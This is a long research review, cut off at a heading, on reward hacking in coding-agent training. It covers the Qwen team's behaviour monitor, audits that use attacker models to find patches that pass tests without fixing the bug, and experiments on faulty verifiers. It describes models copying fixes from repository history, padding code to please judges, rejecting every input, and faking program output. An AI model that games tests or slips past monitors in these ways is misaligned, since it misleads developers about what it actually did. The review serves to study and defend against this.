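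Other developers have had the same problem. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly, and Poolside traced the jump to reward hacking.

### Adding a monitor to the tests

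Tests check only the final state of the code, so they can't distinguish a fix the agent copied from one it worked out itself. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's behaviour. For each rollout, the software records the agent's commands, network connections, use of the project's history, the files it opened and edited, and the final change. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, mostly ways of getting information about the original fix. If it finds a match, the training software lowers the reward.

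The team updates the list during training. It periodically samples recent rollouts, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and an agent reviews them for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring patterns to the list for the next stage.

The team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model with and without the monitor and evaluated both resulting models on three benchmarks. The team called a rollout "clean resolved" if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor, and "hacked resolved" if it passed but triggered the monitor. The table gives percentages of all rollouts, and its last two columns show clean and hacked passes combined.

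| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 | 77.84 | 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 | 74.49 | 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 | 54.04 | 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 | 68.79 | 61.09 |

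On average, the hacked resolved rate fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and the clean resolved rate rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary benchmark score, which counts all passes, fell by nearly eight points. A developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the unmonitored model, which led by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified even though more than half of its passes there had triggered the monitor.

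The 20-point rise in clean passes came from the model taking shortcuts less often, since its success rate on unflagged attempts did not rise. The monitor flagged 37.76% of rollouts from the unmonitored model and 1.31% from the monitored one, so the monitored model had far more attempts that could count as clean. Among unflagged rollouts, the pass rate was about 65% for the unmonitored model and 61% for the monitored one. The tasks in those two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that monitoring made the model worse at repairs. The rise also doesn't mean that the ability to repair software improved by 20 points, because the clean score counts every flagged pass as a failure and the unmonitored model might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut.

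What counts as "hacked" also depends on the monitor, which supplied both the training penalty and the final labels. A policy can respond to the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones the monitor misses, and either would lower the hacked resolved rate. The regular reviews should catch some of the missed shortcuts. Still, the Qwen team measured the 0.56% on its own model with its own monitor, and an outside group using its own labels might get a different figure.

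Some independent evidence suggests that models can recognize clear cases of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy, and checked several detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. However, a monitor used in training has to deal with a policy that earns more reward by avoiding detection, and with ambiguous cases, such as an agent that reads a project's history for ordinary background.

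An audit from outside Alibaba also found that copied fixes account for many benchmark passes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, a code editor company, built an agent to examine rollouts on SWE-bench Pro. The agent classified 63% of the successful repairs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max as cases where the model had retrieved the fix. When Cursor then blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score dropped sharply. The drop is valuable evidence because it does not rely on a judgement of what the model was doing.

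### Why visual design and long projects need other judges

Tests can show that a web page's code runs without errors, but the page may still have overlapping text or a menu that looks wrong when it opens. The Qwen team first had a model score screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging about 26 items per task. During training, policies learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and other actions, carries them out in a real browser, and scores recordings of the result together with the code. Training with this judge gave better results, and the length of the policy's answers stayed stable.

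A whole project written from a description is hard to test because the description lists what the software should do but leaves its internal structure open, so many designs are possible. A full test suite could need hundreds of tests, and tests written in advance may miss problems specific to one design. The team used an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist and writes and runs its own tests for each project's code.

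Such evaluators made elementary mistakes at first. Some read the code without running it, and some repaired it before grading it. To measure their accuracy, the team used the original projects' test suites as an approximate answer key. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of four models, picked the highest-scoring of up to four attempts 70.4% of the time. With an earlier Qwen model as evaluator, accuracy on this measure rose from 57.9% to 67.4% as the team expanded the instructions over four versions, then fell to 59.6% when the team added still more rules.

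### Whether every fixed reward stops working

The Qwen team compares these checks on three criteria. Scalability is whether a check can supply as many verdicts as training requires. Faithfulness is how well its verdicts match what the user wanted, and robustness is how well they keep matching while a policy trains against the check. Tests from pull requests scale well. The quality judge is meant to improve their faithfulness, and the behaviour monitor is meant to improve their robustness.

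The team concludes from this work that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the verifier has to change with it. A fixed reward might fail for two reasons, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

One problem is saturation. Once the policy solves every task in a collection, it learns nothing more from them. This calls for harder tasks, which can be checked in the same way. For example, a contest organizer can set a more difficult problem and still judge it with hidden tests.

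The other reason is that a stronger policy may find more ways around the check. The unmonitored Qwen-Turbo run is good evidence that this can happen. Late in training, its pass rate could stay high while its clean resolved rate fell sharply, so the tests had become a worse measure of the behaviour the team wanted. The web page judge that rewarded longer code failed in a similar way.

Neither case shows that the verifier had to keep changing. The main comparison is between a run with no monitor and one with a monitor that the team updated. A third run, with the monitor left unchanged from the first day, would have shown how much the updates contributed. The team also did not compare the monitor with cutting off network access during these runs. It did disable access in its own evaluations of whole projects, and Cursor's restrictions sharply reduced the scores that depended on retrieval. A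 sealed container is a fixed defence, and it removes the shortcut that gained the most by the team's count, if the task's software can run without downloading anything.

Results from other groups suggest that the risk of reward hacking varies greatly with the model and the environment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave three Qwen models the same supervised training, then reinforcement learning in an environment designed for studying reward hacking. On a separate set of short programming exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after the supervised stage and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many kinds of reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

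A fixed reward can also work well throughout a particular training run. Lego-X, a group that publishes open models, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 real repository issues, using only each project's own tests as the reward. By the group's own measurement, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.4% to 68.2% by training step 110. A longer run or a stronger model might have exposed a weakness in the reward, so this result doesn't refute the claim that verifiers must change as policies become more capable. But a developer with a sealed environment and a limited training run may not need a verifier that changes.

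## How often tests reward wrong fixes: an audit of public training tasks

Measuring how often tests reward wrong fixes requires a second check that doesn't depend on those tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, built such a check and applied it to passing fixes from a model that Rajan had told to cheat and from agents that were trying to solve their tasks, whose work later became training data. The paper's November 2026 version corrects several figures from its first version in June.

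### Attacking the tests

The attack used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is a benchmark rather than a training set. Its tasks come from merged pull requests, as do the tasks in many training collections.

For each task, the attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the issue, the failing tests that a fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with instructions not to copy it. The model proposed up to three patches per task, meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 patches in the tasks' own containers, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed.

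To check whether a passing patch was wrong, Rajan first compared its text with the gold patch, ignoring spacing and comments. If they differed, another model wrote a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The probe ran twice with the gold patch, to exclude inputs whose results vary between runs, and once with the attacker's patch.

Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on some input. Suppose the calendar program that crashes on 29 February is tested with 29 February 2024. A patch that makes an exception for that single day passes. If the probe also enters 29 February 2028, the program works with the gold patch but crashes with the attacker's.

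On three of the 14 tasks, every patch that passed was the gold fix, apart from trivial differences in wording. Excluding these three tasks left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%. Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6%.

The error is larger when the attacker can't see what it is supposed to avoid. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, returned the gold fix in 28 of 91 passing patches when Rajan withheld the excerpt, and in six of 141 when the model could see it. Many fixes are only a line or two long, so the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. The model may also remember some fixes from its training. An audit that relied on the attacker's description of its own patches would count these tasks as broken.

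The table gives the results as percentages of the 49 tasks. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Some patch passes | Hackable | Differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 49.0 | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacking model as much as on the tests. The set of hacked tasks also varies between runs of the same model. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks in total.

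The last column gives a stricter count, because a patch can differ from the gold patch on an input that the issue never mentions and still be a valid fix. If one version of the calendar rejects dates before 1582 and the other accepts them, you can't tell from an issue about 29 February which is right. A person also read the Sonnet 4 patches that passed, and classed some of those that differed from the gold patch as borderline. When only clear hacks are counted, Sonnet 4's rate was eight tasks in 49, or 16.3%.

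None of these percentages can be generalized to the whole benchmark. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose gold patch failed in the test setup, so the sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. The attacker also saw the tests, which a policy in training normally doesn't see.

Rajan also tested whether ordinary models pass hackable tasks more often, using 134 sets of results submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard. These models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests with any patch, correct or not. Most of the gap comes from some tests being easier to pass, and only a modest effect of hackability remained once Rajan pooled the three runs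 and controlled for this difference. A high success rate on flagged tasks is therefore weak evidence that an audit flagged the right ones.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

To see which wrong fixes tests had accepted in practice, rather than which they would accept under attack, Rajan turned to SWE-smith, a public collection of tasks made by adding bugs to working software. Its developers released the 5,016 rollouts they had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each rollout because its patch passed the tests, so the tests selected the training data much as a reward would.

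Rajan recovered the patch from 3,973 rollouts, and 280 of those patches matched the gold fix. The audit covered one of the remaining patches per task in 12 software projects and gave a clear result for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each of the 169 cases, using the issue, both patches and the probe results. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 harmless, typically because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and couldn't decide on 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. The gold patch is therefore a useful comparison, but a patch that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

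The same procedure gave similar results on R2E-Gym, a collection built from real changes to software projects. Of 485 patches with a clear result, 81 (16.7%) differed on a case in the issue, and the reviewing model judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. In a third collection, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, models judged nine of 384 rewarded patches (2.3%) to be wrong.

All the reviewers of this training data were models. The first marked 60 fixes in SWE-smith as wrong. A second, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of them and marked 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% counting only patches that both reviewers marked wrong, or 10.5% counting patches that either did. Models from one company wrote both the probes and the reviews, so the reviewers could miss the same errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be.

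The 57.8% and the 6.9% are compatible because they measure different things. The 57.8% is the share of tasks that a model trying to cheat hacked at least once in several attempts. The 6.9% is a share of patches from an agent that was trying to solve the problem and may never have come across the weakness an attacker would find. The 19.4% lies between them because it includes harmless differences.

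Of the three figures, 6.9% is the most useful to a developer who wants to know how many rewards go to wrong fixes. It is slightly too high because Rajan had already excluded patches identical to the gold fix. But it may also be much too low, because the review covered only patches that differed on a case in the issue. It would usually have missed a patch that fixed the reported bug but broke something else.

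*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured that kind of damage in another public collection, SWE-Gym, using 1,854 different passing patches written by a 9-billion-parameter model. A patch counted as a false positive only if two models from different companies called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same result on the original code and the gold patch, but a different result on the patch in question. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were false positives. Two of the researchers checked 15 of these by hand. One agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12.

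Part of the gap between 6.9% and 26.1% must come from differences in tasks and models. Still, the two audits together suggest that a passing patch is more likely to have broken something unrelated to the reported problem than to have left that problem unfixed. Developers' tests for a pull request concentrate on the new behaviour, and the project's older tests protect only the existing behaviour they cover.

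### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the opposite error, tests that reject correct fixes. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and the 500 tasks that passed became the benchmark. By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of them, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks.

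OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the issue doesn't mention. In one task, the developer's fix added a new function and the tests load that function by name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue doesn't ask for, as they did in the Qwen team's do-while loop task.

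The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, and one would expect unfair tests to be more common among these. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Some of the 362 tasks that nobody re-examined may have the same faults.

A model can pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The test for one of them checks for a parameter name that the issue doesn't require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. When tests are this strict, a pass can reflect the model's training data more than its ability to repair software.

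OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and found 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30%. Some of those tasks have the fault that Rajan measured, which is that their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in less than half as many tasks.

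Training collections are seldom audited this closely, and SWE-gym's results suggest that they need it more. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine every check in the tests of 2,001 tasks. Where either model suspected that a check was unfair, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch on the suspect detail. If the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable, the task counted as faulty. The audit found 1,091 faulty tasks (55%). About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for.

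The faults were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 77, and 57 of those (74%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. Among the tasks it solved some of the time, 20% had such a test. The Qwen team had noticed the same thing in its own unsolved tasks.

Models made these verdicts, but there is good evidence that most are right. Zhang and colleagues repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, without changing the tests. The model then passed about two more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on remeasured, unrepaired tasks didn't change. Adding a single sentence raised one task from no passes to seven.

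### Checking the repairs

A test added to fix a lenient suite has to pass with the gold patch and fail with the wrong one, but tests written by models often fail with the gold patch too. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 tasks that the audit had flagged and ran them on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Typical causes were a wrong file path, a function call that could never work, or an expected result that was the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding these failing tests to the suites would have replaced false positives with false negatives. The 11 tasks included the three on which only the gold fix had passed. Those three had no real exploit to block, which may have raised the failure rate.

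Many hardening methods then ask a model whether the new test would catch the wrong patch. In Rajan's four repair runs, the model answered yes 92 times, and 61 of those answers could be checked by running the tests. The judge was right in 31 cases. In 14 others the test failed on the gold patch, and in the remaining 16 it passed with both patches, so it did not catch the wrong one. In the three runs that had already discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%). In the run without that filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

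Models have similar trouble detecting cheating when they read a whole rollout. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models available in January 2026 on 517 examples. The best model scored 63% on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms.

Rajan's own software had two faults that produced no error messages. One script skipped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code and ran the tests anyway. The repair runs also took their target patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so most of the new tests in three of the four runs targeted the wrong patches. The June version of the paper, which relied on the judge, had reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

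The repair process now runs each test on both the gold patch and the wrong one, and keeps the test only if the gold patch passes and the wrong one fails. With this rule, it produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan has since found in SWE-smith's data. Each test is sure to catch the patch it was written for but may miss other wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues built 493 tests in a similar way, covering 143 of 512 tasks. Those tests caught a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training.

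### The labour behind the automatic verdict

A working test suite can mark millions of attempts without human help, but getting it to that state can take a lot of skilled work. For example, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found that 480 needed some action. They repaired 391 and discarded 89.

First, one model compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, and another examined failed attempts by strong agents to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Then 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In an earlier round, engineers had revised 387 tasks flagged by another automatic audit, so the total labour probably exceeded 404 hours.

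The engineers changed the instructions rather than the tests. One task requires a program that lists the applications on a Mac and, when an application's name is unreadable, uses the name of its folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test required "Sample". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems in a later comparison solved the task.

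An edited instruction might still leave something out, and the engineer who wrote it was less likely to notice because they had seen the answer. So a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The table shows the main defect in each of the 480 tasks.

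| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks were changed, but not all of those tasks had been giving wrong verdicts. For 223 tasks, the only individual change was to files used in grading, often so that the software would run just the relevant tests instead of a project's entire suite, which could run out of memory or time. Another 15 tasks had wording changes that corrected no defect.

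The repaired tasks are much less likely to reject correct solutions. Each of the 642 remaining tasks was solved by at least one of the systems that Dan and colleagues tried, and the best system solved 99.4%. But the engineers wrote almost no new tests, and when they found a weak test suite, they mostly discarded the task. Rajan later used Sonnet 5.5 to search for wrong patches that pass the tests on 100 of the repaired tasks, letting it see the tests on one of its two attempts, and found such patches for 23. Each of the 23 now has a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

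Environments need further fixes during training, because training keeps exposing faults that reviewers missed. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, many of them for programming. They had audited the environments beforehand, yet they made 305 fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories during the run. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 new rollouts for suspicious patterns and reconstructed the three highest-scoring rollouts in each environment to see what the agents had built.

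The commonest way to cheat was to read the answer. In 60 environments, the feedback to the model contained some part of the reference solution or the hidden tests, usually through an error message or a stray piece of data. Other environments paid too much for a constant answer. In one, 93% of the visible cases of a certain type called for the program to reject its input. The three best programs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, about four fifths of it from rejecting everything, while the best honest program scored 0.37. One of the team's remedies is to compute the credit as

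credit = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything then gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, one that accepts everything also gets 0, and a perfect program gets 1.

Many of the fixes addressed problems other than cheating. In 34 environments the team corrected wrong grading or impossible tasks, and in 49 it dealt with crashes and similar failures that ended rollouts early. Zarov and colleagues warn in particular about failures recorded as a score of zero, because the training software can't distinguish them from real zeros. These false zeros also don't occur at random. For instance, if agents that test their work thoroughly are more likely to run out of memory, the false zeros will teach the policy to test less.

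The defences also caused errors. In 23 environments, the team had to correct protections that blocked legitimate programs or grading that hid results. Most of the checks that run alongside a program now raise a warning without changing the score, and the team uses real rollouts to measure how much legitimate work each new restriction blocks.

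## What faulty tests do to the model trained on them: two experiments

Rajan's audit counted the wrong fixes that tests accept, but did not train a model on those tests. Two later experiments trained models on faulty verdicts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a verifier for arithmetic, and one of those faults destroyed a model's ability to do the arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on weak and strong tests for the same programming exercises and found almost no difference in ability. The theory of imperfect verifiers explains part of the difference between the two results.

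### Verifiers that err at random

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, its expected reward is

f + (t − f)p

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, raising the policy's success rate from 30% to 40% increases the expected reward from 0.41 to 0.48. With a perfect verifier, the expected reward would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, so the faulty verifier gives only 0.7 times the increase. This factor, t − f, is Youden's index, J.

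The constant f drops out of GRPO because the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the average advantage of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong answer by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, at a success rate of 30%, this gap is 1.42, compared with 2.18 for a perfect verifier. Right answers still become more common, but more slowly. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

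Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. With J at 0.5, the policy would need roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. This conclusion holds only when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so noise that weakens the reward's effect leaves the policy closer to where it started.

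The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. During training, they ran each problem's tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each result in the table is an average of five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
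|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show that a policy trained on noisy verdicts eventually catches up.

In the two rows with J at 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The J/σ formula may explain this. When the verifier rejects most right programs, passes are rare, so σ is small and each pass has a large advantage. If every problem had the initial success rate of 12.8%, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong programs would be 1.56 with the verifier that rejects right programs and 0.68 with the one that accepts wrong programs. Rad and colleagues instead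 relate the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when the verifier never rejects a right program, which is the opposite of what happened.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a coarser kind of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises with three tests each, and reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. Without noise, the average score on 90 other exercises, measured with correct verdicts, was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of this with up to 20% of groups reversed, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

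Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to one group in five, four updates push the model in the right direction for each one that pushes it in the wrong direction, so 60% of the signal remains on average. Flipping the results of individual rollouts instead changes which rollouts in the group look better than others. At a noise rate of 10%, this lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

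Models also differ in how much reward noise they can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites mathematics runs by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% without noise and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

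### A wrong program that passes every time

The noise in these experiments was random and changed from one attempt to the next, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. For example, the nearly right program for finding the largest total in a list fails only when every number is negative. If the tests include no such list, the program earns the full reward whenever the policy writes it. Plesner and colleagues say that their noise does not model persistent errors of this kind.

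Suppose 30 of a policy's 100 attempts are right, five are that nearly right program, and the other 65 are wrong and fail the tests. The tests accept all the right programs and five of the 70 wrong ones, so t is 1, f is 0.07 and J is 0.93. If the tests' errors were random, training would eventually bring the success rate close to 100%. But the five earn the same reward as the 30. If training removes the failing programs and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions, the policy ends up right 86% of the time.

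By then, the tests accept every wrong program the policy writes. The value of f has risen from 0.07 to 1 and J has fallen to zero, although nobody has changed the tests. An error rate measured before training describes the programs the policy wrote then, and training changes what it writes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both rates can drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

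Training may change the proportions of the passing programs. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the most common of several rewarded approaches gradually displaces the others, because the policy samples and reinforces it more often. By the same mathematics, a wrong approach should displace the right ones if the tests always accept it and the policy starts out using it more than any single right approach.

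### Planting faults in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always work out the right answer to these problems, so they could track the models' true accuracy alongside the reward from the faulty verifier. Training ran for up to 500 steps with DAPO, using four rollouts per problem. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

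Rejecting correct answers only delayed learning, even when the errors followed a fixed pattern. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then improved much as usual. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. The Qwen model began answering in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Accuracy then rose in both cases, after a longer delay.

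This kind of recovery is possible only if the verifier accepts some form of the right answer. If a test requires a function name that the request never mentions, and the model never guesses it, no answer passes and training has nothing to reinforce. Egashira and colleagues likewise point out that a model can't learn anything from a subject area if the verifier rejects every answer in it.

Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. With nearly every rollout rewarded, training stalled at a lower accuracy than models had reached with a perfect verifier.

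The researchers then cut the accepted range in half, so that it lay entirely above or below the right answer. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The clearest contrast came from verifiers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, as the trained model mostly did. To use "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. In one published example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

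Egashira and colleagues measure this connection with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that rollouts containing a phrase would have if a perfect verifier marked them. If three answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. A phrase that appears in one right answer and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.26, and a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has −0.77.

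The researchers repeated the training with many short phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly. So two verifiers that accept the same share of wrong answers before training can affect the model very differently, depending on what else the policy does when it gives the answers that pass.

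Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to give right answers alongside it. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. A developer of programming tasks could try something similar by running a slow, thorough test suite on a fraction of the steps, but the suite would still be imperfect, and the experiment didn't test this approach.

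### Comparing weak and strong programming tests

Zhang studied faults that were already in a published test suite. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests to each MBPP exercise, which originally had about three. Zhang trained five pairs of models on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The two models in each pair had the same settings and random seed, but one was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added tests.

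Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criteria before seeing the results. It used 292 exercises that the models had not trained on, from MBPP and a similar collection. Zhang scored both models with the added tests, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on them.

The models trained on the added tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a harmless difference. On the training exercises, however, the models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought those models were considerably better.

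The gap is small, but so was the benefit of training. Both sets of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. The result rules out a large loss of ability, but not the loss of a substantial part of what training added. Repeating the comparison with a model that has more to gain would be a stronger test. Plesner and colleagues' larger model, for example, rose from 0.487 to about 0.89 on MBPP, partly because it learned to finish its answers in time.

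#### What the extra reward paid for

A program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones may still be correct, because the added tests have faults too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 such programs from the main model's training, using written rules for each exercise. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty test rejected, programs that failed on inputs the exercise doesn't allow, and programs that ran out of time.

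The estimate fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang found additional innocent explanations for failures. The programs cluster in a limited number of exercises, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. Two other small models gave 45.37% and 62.78%, the second after a less thorough check. In all three cases, much of the disputed reward went to programs with real bugs.

A check that took little compute before training predicted which exercises would produce the most false positives. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. The higher this share, the more false positives the exercise produced during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% in the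 others. About half of all false positives came from 18 exercises, so repairing a few test suites could remove many of them, provided someone first checks that the added tests are correct.

#### Why the wrong programs did not take over

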